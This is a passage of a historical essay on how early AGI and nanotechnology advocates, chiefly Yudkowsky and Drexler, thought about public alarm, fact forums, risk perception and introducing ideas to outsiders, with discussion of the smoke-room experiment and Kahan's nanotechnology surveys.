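Milestones wouldn't settle how close AGI was, because each one has two explanations. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory at the board game Go was better evidence of general progress, but he still couldn't say whether it meant AGI was ten years away. Some researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, or once their machines seemed intelligent in conversation, but he argued that AGI would have more or less arrived by then.

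Yudkowsky didn't expect a clear sign to help much anyway. He compared people who put off safety work to donors who plan to give "next year" and are still saying so a year later. He proposed a test for anyone who felt too uncertain to act. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years imagines that everyone else agrees, both on the odds and on what people should do about it. If acting then feels easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't holding them back.

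Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a general panic, but he expected it to be set off by something like a Hollywood film and to be about fairly trivial dangers. A poll showing widespread worry about AI therefore wouldn't refute him. An event would count against him if it led people who had disagreed about AGI to agree that it was close, know that others agreed, and act without embarrassment.

### Smoke in the waiting room

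Yudkowsky's main evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. The researchers asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let in white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, and some were in groups of three who all didn't know about the smoke. Others sat with two actors the researchers had told to ignore it. According to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the actors glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their forms, and if the student asked about it they said "I dunno". The researchers stopped after six minutes.

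| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% (1 of 10 students) |

The groups did worse than the table suggests, because three people have three chances to report. If each had behaved like a student alone, the chance that all three would stay put would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percent, so someone should have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups. For only 38 percent of groups to report it, each student's chance of reporting would have to fall from 75 percent to about 15 percent. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent, but that is still well below 98. Groups were also slower. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75 percent of students alone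 had reported the smoke after four minutes, compared with 12 percent of groups.

The experiment doesn't show why the students sat still. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* gives the two standard explanations. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone hides their worry and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. The other is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves the job to somebody else. The 2017 essay relies on the first, but there is good evidence that the second also matters. In another of the pair's experiments, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. A Macmillan textbook reports that 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see one another, so they couldn't have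 taken the others' calm as a sign of safety. If people are leaving AI to someone else, an alarm that everyone hears may not make them act.

Grace (2021), who had led the survey of AI researchers, doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky said. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings. A woman who is alone gets up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. She suggested that an alarm may help more modestly, by giving a cautious person something to point to if others think them silly.

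Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less careful, but she argued that they don't usually need an alarm to escape a danger. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and the few people who risk looking foolish make it easier for others to follow. For example, people came to believe that the world was round without any alarm. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of her essay, replied that the rarity of alarms was the problem, because a way of creating common knowledge takes money and effort to set up, and nobody has done that for most risks.

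Other readers looked for ways to make an alarm. One argued on LessWrong that people leave a building when they hear a fire bell because schools drill them to, so perhaps researchers could choose a milestone in advance and practise responding to it. But it is hard to get people to agree on a milestone. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer for newcomers, lists chess, Go, art and driving among the feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that most people did not see them that way when machines achieved them. Some did treat the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a partial alarm.

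Yudkowsky's historical examples drew a different objection. On the forum MetaFilter, a commenter called zabuni (2017) complained that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the commenter was born. Yudkowsky had said that people also call things distant when they really are distant, but a list of inventions that arrived early doesn't show how often that happens. One LessWrong reader made a better case for Yudkowsky's conclusion with a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until you get a one, then before each roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more. In the same way, a forecaster can reason correctly and still get no warning that an invention is close.

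The waiting room is a reasonable model of a conference panel or a laboratory team, where a few people who care about one another's opinion watch the same thing and decide whether to speak. It is a much poorer model of a country, where people have years to read, argue and change their minds, rather than the six minutes the students had. A country also has journalists, campaigners and politicians who may gain from raising the alarm first. In a society of millions, somebody has nearly always given a warning already, and the experiment didn't test whether a warning spreads after that. Latané and Darley counted a group as having responded as soon as one member reported the smoke, so they measured how hard it is to go first.

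The students were also facing a question with a right answer, since anyone who sees a room fill with smoke should tell someone. With AI, a person who does nothing may be hiding their fear or may have concluded that the danger is small or far off, and observers can't tell which. Anonymous surveys can help. If Yudkowsky is right about embarrassment, people should admit to more worry in private than they show in front of colleagues and friends. If they are just as calm in private, they probably don't believe there is an urgent danger.

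## What did the nanotechnology campaigners think society needed, and what happened once the public heard?

In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that introduced molecular nanotechnology to general readers, Eric Drexler predicted that breakthroughs in nanotechnology and AI would grow steadily more obvious until they "seize public attention". People would then want policies and would take up whatever proposals were available, good or bad. If a sound set of ideas had begun to spread by then, he thought, public opinion would be "more likely to jump in a sensible direction when the crisis nears".

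### Why foresight had to be public

The crisis would begin with the first assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. A government that had one could make many more within days and use them to produce weapons faster than ever before. It would also stop needing workers and soldiers, and Drexler feared that a dictatorship might then kill the people it no longer needed. Defences would lag behind, because a dangerous self-copying machine is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

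Drexler's technical answers were sealed laboratories that nothing could leave intact, assemblers with built-in limits on what they could make, and "active shields", automatic defences that would attack dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack germs. Each would raise questions that most people couldn't answer, such as whether a shield could also be used as an offensive weapon. Drexler cited a survey in which 85 percent of American adults said that most citizens lacked the knowledge to choose which technologies to develop, and he agreed.

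But Drexler didn't want to leave the answers to experts either. He thought that officials hid their mistakes, that interest groups promoted the specialists who suited them, and that the public learned to judge a claim about oil spills by whether the speaker worked for Exxon. He also thought nobody could stop the technology, and that if the democracies made a fatal error, it would probably be because people were confused about what different policies would lead to.

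Drexler therefore asked for institutions that would let outsiders see what the experts knew and where they were guessing. He expected awareness to spread widely, largely on its own, but thought only a minority needed to act. Success would not require "a sudden, universal enlightenment and mobilization", only a growing community of people who worked out solutions and publicised them.

### How a fact forum works

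Drexler's main proposal was a public procedure for settling technical disputes, which the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed in 1967. Kantrowitz had worked out how to bring missile warheads back through the atmosphere without burning them up, as Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* recounts. He had also advised NASA to reach the Moon with several smaller rockets and join their loads in orbit, which promised to save billions of dollars. According to Drexler, nobody answered Kantrowitz's arguments, and the report ended up in a White House safe. Journalists called the procedure a "science court", but Drexler preferred "fact forum" and kept "science court" for government-run versions.

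A forum starts with a policy dispute in which the two sides also disagree about the facts. The organisers nominate a referee and a panel of technically trained people from neighbouring fields, and each side can reject panellists it considers biased. Each side then ranks the facts it considers most important. A claim counts as factual if some experiment or observation could prove it wrong. The forum can consider how often the local mosquitoes carry encephalitis, but not whether people should prefer the risk of encephalitis to the risk of pesticide poisoning.

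The referee starts with the claims at the top of each list and takes both sides through rounds of argument, cross-examination and negotiation to find wording they can accept. Where they still disagree, the panel writes an opinion on what the evidence supports and what remains uncertain. The forum publishes the arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions, but recommends no policy. Drexler thought the forum would need no legal power, because people would stop listening to advocates who refused to defend their case in public.

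On 24 May 1985, Kantrowitz tried the idea at Dartmouth College on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Mandel (1986) described the event in *Star Wars*, an article for the college's alumni magazine. Edward Gerry, a member of a team advising Reagan on the technology, faced Richard Garwin, a physicist who opposed the plan. They agreed on so much in the morning that they had almost nothing left to discuss in the open session that afternoon. Kantrowitz was "absolutely flabbergasted". The two men settled on fifteen statements, including one that a workable defence could not let an enemy place mines within lethal range of its equipment in space.

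Mandel admitted that these were hardly breakthroughs, but the national campaigns offered much less. Supporters of the plan ran a television advertisement with a child's crayon drawing and a little girl talking about a "Peace Shield", and opponents ran one with a frightened little boy. Each advertisement probably reached far more people than the fifteen statements.

In *The Science Court*, Allan Mazur (1993) drew lessons from this and similar trials. Mazur, a sociologist with a background in physics, had independently proposed much the same procedure and then worked with Kantrowitz. He had refereed a trial at Syracuse University on whether high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements. When the critics of the power lines listed their claims, their opponents called the list vague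 and untestable. The critics rewrote it, and their opponents found it much improved.

Mazur found it easy in practice to separate facts from policy, which critics of the science court had said nobody could do. Opponents also disagreed about fewer facts than they had supposed. In one trial at Berkeley, about chemicals leaking from the Love Canal dump in New York State, the two advocates agreed on eleven statements. The few questions left over were always ones that nobody could answer with the existing data. A panel of judges could only report that the data were insufficient, so Mazur suggested doing without the panel.

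In every case Mazur described, the side losing the political fight was keen to take part, while the winning side needed prodding, apparently because it had little to gain and something to lose. This is a serious problem for Drexler's plan, because he had expected both sides to volunteer, each confident that it was right and would win. If the pattern holds, a fact forum is hardest to arrange once a policy has strong backing, which is when a mistake about the facts could do the most damage.

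The US government came close to a full-scale test. Under President Ford, a task force drew up a procedure, and some 250 scientists, lawyers, administrators and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific societies had also endorsed one, but within days Jimmy Carter replaced Ford and the plan faded away. Sixteen years later Mazur recommended keeping the procedure in universities, where it was a good educational exercise, and not pushing it further.

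### Criticism that readers can find

The other institution Drexler proposed was hypertext publishing, a worldwide electronic library in which anyone could publish and any passage could link to any other. The World Wide Web now does much of this, but Drexler also wanted links that worked in both directions, so that someone reading a claim could immediately find published criticism of it. He argued that bad ideas survive refutation in print because people who read them seldom see the reply. Authors would also be able to mark an old version as retracted and replace it with a corrected one.

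He thought the most important benefit, though the least vivid, would be helping people see when an argument had stood up to criticism. People find it hard to tell whether an argument has no serious flaw or they just haven't heard about the flaw. If critics could attach objections where every reader would see them, an argument that had been public for years with no good objection attached would deserve some trust. He predicted that such systems would be cheap enough for a mass market within ten years, which was a good forecast for the web.

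At a gathering in November 1995, members of Drexler's Foresight Institute planned to put its material on nanotechnology online and to work on two-way links and filters for the web, according to the institute's history. Ka-Ping Yee, a programmer, later built a service for the institute called CritLink, which let readers attach comments to other people's web pages. CritLink never became a standard part of web browsers.

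In 1996, after *Scientific American* published a sceptical article about nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute replied on its own website. Its *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* presents the exchange as an example of how the web allowed a detailed reply to a published article. But a subscriber reading the magazine in print would not have seen the reply, which was the problem two-way links were meant to solve.

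Better links might not have brought people's views closer together anyway. Drexler proposed that readers filter out rubbish by relying on publishers and reviewers they respected, and he assumed they would choose reviewers more for accuracy than for agreeing with them. But people who trusted different reviewers would see different objections, and each group could conclude that its beliefs had survived criticism.

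The institute seems to have devoted much less time to fact forums than to conferences and prizes. It organised a research conference in 1989, an invitation-only one in 1991 and another seventeen technical conferences between 1993 and 2014. It also awarded prizes for research and, between 2000 and 2007, eight prizes for explaining nanotechnology to the public. This work helped to build a scientific community, but conferences for researchers who hope to advance a technology don't publicly test whether it is feasible or safe. In a short video about a public debate (Foresight Institute, 2016), the institute's president, Julia Bossmann, still argued that engineers alone shouldn't answer the big questions about AI and nanotechnology.

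### Grey goo

Drexler had written that ideas break up as they travel, so people might hear about the danger of nanotechnology without hearing about active shields, and despair. Something like this happened with "grey goo", a phrase from a few paragraphs in his book about tough, self-copying machines that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. The same chapter gives more space to governments that might misuse the technology.

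In an afterword written in 1990, he said that the book had presented the problem misleadingly and that the enormous problem was abuse. He argued that engineers had little reason to build a replicator that could survive in the wild, and that they wouldn't do so by accident, any more than they would accidentally build a car that could refuel itself from tree sap.

Far more people heard about grey goo than about the correction. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about grey goo in a widely read essay published in 2000. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

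In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed spending nearly $500 million on it in the first year. It covered almost any research on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, so the money went mostly to materials, electronics, chemistry and medicine, and hardly any to assemblers. In 1986 Drexler had briefly considered the risk that people would hear of nanotechnology without hearing of its dangers, but dismissed it because the world was already wary of technology. In 1990 he added that serious public debate would begin once serious development did. A debate did begin, but much of it was about this broader kind of nanotechnology rather than assemblers.

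Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made the best-known case against assemblers. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control a chemical reaction atom by atom, and that there wasn't room for them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they carried would tend to stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complex molecules without gripping each atom separately.

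*Chemical & Engineering News* published a longer exchange between them in December 2003. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but pointed out that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines relied on something like enzymes, they would have the same limits, and if they didn't, Drexler had to say what chemistry they would use instead. Drexler answered that his machines would work like a factory, with conveyors and mechanical arms bringing reactive molecules together in the right positions. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together was not enough to make them react as the designer wanted.

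Smalley then told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Hundreds of schoolchildren in the Houston area had written essays about nanotechnology before Smalley gave them a talk, and he had read thirty of the essays. Nearly half of the thirty writers assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

A fact forum could have considered whether mechanical arms can guide chemical reactions well enough to build useful products, since that is a question of fact. A referee might have made Drexler specify one reaction in detail and made Smalley say whether it would fail. In the magazine, each man could choose which of the other's points to answer.

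Drexler later blamed a public misreading of his book for making molecular manufacturing taboo for about a decade. In his account, notably in *Radical Abundance* (2013), popular culture replaced his idea of tiny factories with swarms of "nanobots". Scientists and officials who had just won large budgets for nanotechnology then wanted nothing to do with a subject that frightened people.

Smalley's simpler explanation was that chemists ignored assemblers because assemblers wouldn't work, and objected to Drexler because he was frightening people with an impossible machine. The Foresight Institute's history is surprisingly sympathetic to such critics. It says scientists didn't want the public to expect medical miracles they couldn't yet see how to perform, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible. It also acknowledges that Drexler himself had described grey goo. In later designs, he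 and his colleagues replaced the swarms with a sealed desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven.

Both accounts can be partly true. Chemists who thought assemblers were impossible wouldn't have worked on them even if the public had been calm, so fear isn't needed to explain why few people did. But fear does help explain why critics attacked the idea so fiercely, since scientists usually ignore ideas they consider hopeless. The technical question stayed open. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, reviewing the federal programme for Congress, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems might perform, and called for experiments. Mazur's trials had ended the same way, with disputes that couldn't be settled without data that didn't exist.

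### What the public had heard

The general public had probably not misread Drexler, because most people had heard almost nothing about nanotechnology. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of Americans from December 2006, twenty years after *Engines of Creation*. Of about 1,500 people who read only a brief definition of nanotechnology, 53 percent had previously heard nothing about it, 28 percent had heard just a little, and 5 percent had heard a lot.

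They also didn't seem especially frightened. After reading the definition, 53 percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 36 percent thought the opposite. Opinion might have been different in 2003, and it may have differed in other countries. But the people who made assemblers a taboo subject were probably reacting to journalists, novelists and one another, or to a public panic they expected but that never came.

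Drexler worried a good deal about public ignorance. He held a qualified version of the information-deficit model, the assumption that people resist or ignore a technology mainly because they lack information about it. Meyer, who writes on science communication, notes that the view of the public as deficient in knowledge has survived decades of criticism. Drexler expected some people to oppose an open future because of their values, and others to reject new ideas by reflex. But he thought disagreements about facts would be far greater, and that many of them would come from "simple ignorance".

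Polls on nanotechnology seemed to support the model. In the survey by Kahan and colleagues, 81 percent of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the version of the study published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, called this the "familiarity hypothesis".

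To test it, the team ran an experiment with 1,862 people from a large online panel, weighted to match the US population. About 1,500 saw only the definition, and about 350 also read two short paragraphs. One described possible benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, better sunscreens, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The other said that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some materials might harm people who breathed them in and that invisible devices might threaten privacy. Neither paragraph mentioned assemblers or grey goo.

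The researchers also measured people's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian (more concerned with the community than with individual freedom). They expected hierarchical individualists to play down the dangers of industry and egalitarian communitarians to take them seriously. Everyone rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, from 1 if its risks would greatly outweigh its benefits to 4 if its benefits would greatly outweigh its risks.

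| Group | Average after the definition only | Average after the added paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| People unfamiliar with nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Information made almost no difference to the average, but it moved the two cultural groups in opposite directions. Among people who saw only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists. Among those who read the extra paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. The gap shifted by 0.32 points on a scale that spans three points.

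This is strong evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, since people who knew little about nanotechnology didn't become more favourable on average. It is weaker evidence that nanotechnology was about to divide the country. The shift is only about a tenth of the scale, and even the egalitarian communitarians' average stayed slightly above the midpoint of 2.5. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, fewer than 90 for each of the four combinations of values, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. But they set the dividing line between groups near the middle of each scale, so the averages include many people with mild views and may understate the split among those with strong ones.

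If information didn't make people favourable to nanotechnology, some other difference must explain why the well-informed were. People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about those. They were more likely to be men, to have more education and to hold individualistic values. The researchers estimated that a white man with a doctorate and fairly strong individualistic values had a 63 percent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10 percent for an African American who was average in other respects. Dan Kahan, the study's lead author, said in a Pew Charitable Trusts press release, *Nanotechnology* (2008), that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

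That description would fit many Extropians, who were mostly male and often libertarian. They had read about nanotechnology early and liked what they read, so they naturally supposed that other people would react the same way once they were informed. Kahan's results suggest that the Extropians' values helped produce both their interest and their optimism.

### What information can do

The experiment tested a crude form of the information-deficit model, in which a few balanced, unattributed sentences make people more favourable to a technology. In the paragraph on risks, participants read that research was inconclusive, so they had few established facts to accept or reject and would naturally have relied on their general views about business and government. The study doesn't show how they would have reacted to clear findings from people they trusted, or to months of public discussion, so a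 better version of the model could still be right.

Kahan and colleagues thought that people with different values could come to accept the same facts if communicators framed them in a way that didn't threaten anyone's values. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which helped fund the research, published a follow-up study of how framing could widen or narrow the cultural split. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, Kahan later emphasised that the public readily accepts the best available evidence on most scientific questions. People use far more science than they could check, and bitter disputes such as the one over nuclear power are exceptions.

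In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues published a broader study, a meta-analysis that pooled 193 nationally representative surveys carried out in 40 countries since 1989. People who knew more scientific facts tended to have slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between them. The link varied little between countries but considerably between areas of science.

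Knowledge and attitudes are weakly linked, as advocates of the information-deficit model can fairly point out, but surveys of this kind can't show that knowledge caused the attitudes. People who already like science may learn more of it, just as people who already liked technology learned about nanotechnology first. Even if knowledge is the cause, such a weak link gives little reason to expect teaching people more science to change many minds.

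Drexler said in 1990 that he was trying to promote understanding of nanotechnology and its consequences, not nanotechnology itself, but both studies asked how favourable people were towards it. A reader whom he had fully persuaded would have expected enormous benefits and enormous dangers, and might have picked any answer on Kahan's scale. The studies didn't test his remedy either. Kahan's readers saw a balanced summary by an unnamed author rather than a list of facts that Garwin and Gerry had both accepted after a morning of cross-examination.

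## How did they plan to introduce their ideas to outsiders?

Drexler wanted anyone who read a claim to be able to find criticism of it immediately. Yudkowsky worried more about what strangers should read first, because he thought some would panic if they met the whole idea at once. He gave his answer in part 3.3 of "The Plan to Singularity", "Memetics strategy". Memetics is the study of how ideas, or "memes", spread from mind to mind, but in these circles the word also meant designing ideas to spread.

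In *SITE*, the email that announced the Plan to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (2000) listed the length of each of the Plan's chapters. Communication takes up 36 of the 403 kilobytes, not much more than the 28 devoted to what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI. Copies of the Plan on other people's websites preserve a version he last changed in April 2001.

Yudkowsky no longer stands behind the Plan. On his personal website he writes that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", but he doesn't specify there which of his ideas about persuasion he now thinks were wrong. In an older, more specific note, which he put at the top of the Plan after founding the Singularity Institute, he listed the open-source method, the timetable and the advice on setting up an institute among the parts that events had made outdated. He did not list the communication strategy.

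Yudkowsky wanted to gain more supporters without creating opponents, since no group yet opposed the work directly. These aims conflicted because an idea that excites one reader may horrify another, and he thought a more shocking version would strengthen both reactions.

### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky used a scale of "future shock", which he had published in 1999, to judge how much an audience could take. The term was the writer Alvin Toffler's name for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly.

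| Level | What a person can consider calmly | Who is typically there |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology already in everyday use, such as television | Most people |
| SL1 | The frontier of current technology, such as virtual reality | Early adopters and readers of *Wired* |
| SL2 | Medicine that stops ageing | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Molecular nanotechnology and human-level AI | Extropians and other transhumanists |
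| SL4 | The singularity, with minds far beyond the human level | Singularitarians |

A person's level depends on what they can think about without alarm, whether or not they expect it to happen. People soon used the scale differently. In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list suggested that New Agers would score as high as Extropians. Yudkowsky replied that the scale was meant to measure what no longer shocked a person, and that New Agers, who could still be impressed by pyramids, belonged at about minus three. He conceded that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people, and thought he should probably revise the document to match.

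The Plan's general rule was to avoid, where possible, moving a reader up more than two levels at once. A science-fiction fan at SL2 could read a concrete description of superhuman minds, but a *Wired* reader at SL1 should get nothing beyond nanotechnology and human-level AI. Most people were at SL0, and two levels would take them only as far as longer lives. Yudkowsky thought nobody could say much about the singularity below SL3, so he accepted that the general public might have to jump three levels.

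*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a short Foresight Institute post, invites readers to place themselves on the scale and calls it "a key tool of memetic engineering". The institute suggested that readers had probably found their level if lower ones seemed boring and higher ones flaky. It said it wasn't endorsing any level as correct, but also that careful wording could move people up. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because there is little reason to move people up a scale unless the higher levels are better.

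The same confusion led to a dispute on LessWrong. In *shock levels are point estimates*, a blogger treated the levels as beliefs about which technologies will arrive, and found it odd that people mostly move up the levels. Rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict that their own estimates will rise, because if they expect a rise, they should raise the estimates now.

The blogger's explanation uses molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion as four imagined technologies. An ignorant futurist gives each a 20 percent chance of arriving within a century, while a knowledgeable one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 percent, respectively. Both sets add up to 0.8, so both futurists expect the same number of new technologies on average. But if they describe only the most likely future, the ignorant futurist leaves out all four technologies and the knowledgeable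 one includes molecular manufacturing. The knowledgeable futurist then appears to have a higher shock level. The blogger makes an exception for SL4, which concerns the consequences of one technology rather than the number that arrive.

Several readers objected that the scale had never measured belief. One compared it to standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month, which would predictably make you less afraid of heights. Another, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen.

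The readers were right about Yudkowsky's definition, so the scale is of limited use to a campaign. It may help an author predict whether an idea will frighten people, but people can be comfortable with an idea they don't believe. Yudkowsky's argument about children raised on computers has the same weakness. He later complained, in *Eutopia is Scary*, about people who reason "I shock you therefore I'm right", but a reader's calm is no better evidence that an idea is right.

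### Three kinds of document

Yudkowsky knew he had to justify leaving things out. Scientists are supposed to mention every serious objection to a theory, and good journalists are supposed to give readers the whole story and let them decide. He admitted that the journalists' argument would have been hard to answer in 1990. By 2000, though, a printed article could include a web address, so he treated the article as an introduction to a set of linked pages. Some readers would stop partway through the article, some would finish it and stop there, and some would go on to the linked pages.

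He sorted documents by how readers would reach them. A first-step document is a magazine article, television interview or web page that outsiders link to, and most of its audience has never heard of the singularity. A second-step document is a page the first one refers to, so its readers were interested, amused or horrified enough to look it up. Third-step documents are all the other pages on the subject, for committed readers and anyone who keeps following links.

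Under Yudkowsky's guideline, a magazine article for readers at SL1 or SL2 could introduce the claim that machines may become much more intelligent than people and use that intelligence to help us. It could say that nanotechnology and AI are coming and that nobody can predict what a greater intelligence would think of, and it could appeal to the hope of healing the world. It should leave out "Powers", Vinge's word for godlike machine minds, and the feedback loop in which an AI keeps improving itself. For writers short of space, Yudkowsky offered a question: if computing speed doubles every two years, what happens when AIs are doing the research? That question introduces the feedback loop, so he was evidently willing to break his own guideline for a quick effect.

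A reader who typed in the web address would learn what the author really expected. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could eventually rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. He didn't want readers to learn before this point that an organised group of Singularitarians existed. He admitted he hadn't thought much about how shocking a second-step document should be. His own example, *Staring Into the Singularity*, contained as much future shock as he could put into it.

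Further links would lead to the technical case. There the reader would learn about the "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, and why Yudkowsky would have preferred to have one as early as 2005. He thought nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. The Plan itself was a third-step document. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) was another, and he opens it by regretting that he had written it for people who already knew the issues well enough to have taken a position.

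All three versions follow an honesty rule that Yudkowsky called "invariance under the whole story". The amount of detail and the scale of events may change between versions, but the reasoning and the emotions must stay the same. People who read on shouldn't feel that the article was a lie. Writers also mustn't say anything they don't believe, or appeal to an emotion they wouldn't rely on themselves.

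The rule forbids some convenient simplifications. A writer who expected machines to rebuild the solar system couldn't instead describe slightly cleverer humans making useful discoveries, because the writer wouldn't believe that story and anyone who read further would find out. But the writer could say that greater minds might help us and stay vague about how. Readers would then imagine whatever they could cope with, and if they later learned more, they would blame their own imaginations rather than the author.

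### Recruits first, the public last

Yudkowsky found it so hard to balance the different audiences that he proposed to "wing it", but he suggested starting with founders, funders, writers and exceptionally good programmers. He meant to find them through the technology site Slashdot, the magazine *Mondo 2000* and science-fiction magazines such as *Analog*.

Once the institute looked reputable, he wanted to win over Silicon Valley in what he called the "Silicon Crusade", with articles in *Wired* and support from respected figures such as the programmer Eric S. Raymond. He had dropped an earlier idea of approaching such people directly because most of them did not take calls from strangers. He would have to wait for them to read an article and get in touch.

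He wanted to address the general public only if it became necessary, or if the movement had enough money to fight a public controversy. Waiting for a controversy to start would let somebody else frame it. But he thought it might be best if the singularity could arrive without ever becoming a matter of public policy. If technophiles took up the subject and the mainstream media followed, he would publish mild, favourable material quickly and hold back the more shocking parts until people were certain to discuss them anyway.

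His budget followed the same order. With roughly $10 million, the institute could employ one or two people to write about the singularity. It would need between $100 million and $1 billion before it could begin "large-scale evangelism."

His recruiting estimate helps explain why the public came last. At his rate of one helper per 1,000 ordinary readers, or one per 100 readers already at SL2 or SL3, finding ten helpers would require about 10,000 ordinary readers or 1,000 preselected ones. But if each of 1,000 ordinary readers independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of helping, there would be a 37 percent chance that none did. It would take about 3,000 readers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one helper.

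The institute could begin with only two full-time programmers and a few others, so a handful of well-placed articles might have been enough. If all of the roughly 200 million adults in the United States had read one, the same rate of one helper per thousand readers would have produced 200,000 helpers and left 199.8 million people who knew about the singularity and did nothing to help. Making the whole public aware would have been a very inefficient way for him to recruit.

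Yudkowsky based this rough estimate on visitors to his own website about the meaning of life, who were probably more curious about large questions than the average magazine reader, so the true rate may have been lower. The decision to leave the public until last also depended heavily on how many readers would become opponents, but he gave no figure for this, only his impression that a substantial fraction would react badly. If one in 100 became opponents, an article for a general audience would create ten opponents for every helper.

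### The Ten Suggestions

The day after he announced the Plan, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed its advice in *Memetics* into ten commandments, which he wrote in mock-biblical English and called "suggestions". Some of them concern tone. Writers should keep a sense of humour, ask their audience to take the subject seriously, and make people share any strong emotion they feel. They should convey enough future shock for people to notice, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night". In an interview, they shouldn't act out the script an opponent of technology expects.

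Other suggestions deal with limited space. Nobody can cover the singularity in 2,500 words, so the writer should put most caveats on a web page and mention it in the article. The tenth suggestion repeats the honesty rule.

The sixth and seventh cover which arguments to use. Writers were to begin with knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, and leave immortality and wealth until later, because audiences had learned to reject those as reasons. According to the Plan, fifty years of television had taught people that eternal life was unnatural, and complaining about superstition would not undo this. People would respond better to courage, the joy of healing the world and the "holiness" of creating a mind free of hate. Yudkowsky believed that people in rich countries were starved of meaning, and predicted that with the right appeal his side could beat hostility to technology "hands-down".

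He had no evidence that it would be so easy. Values seem to shape how people judge a new technology, as in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, but they can lead people to welcome it or reject it. Someone who wants to explore the universe might be thrilled by the birth of a new mind, while a religious reader might be offended to hear it called holy.

Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, replied the same day that holding back the shock "takes half the fun out of it". He joked that transhumanists would offer everyone a chance to avoid "the scythe of natural selection", but would never shirk the duty to wield the blade. The Plan had just warned that journalists quote the most exciting sentence out of context, which Yudkowsky had learned from experience with a friendly writer. Bradbury had now posted an ideal sentence for that purpose to a mailing list with hundreds of readers. The approach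 relied on enthusiasts holding back, and nobody could make the Extropians do that.

### Informing readers or managing them

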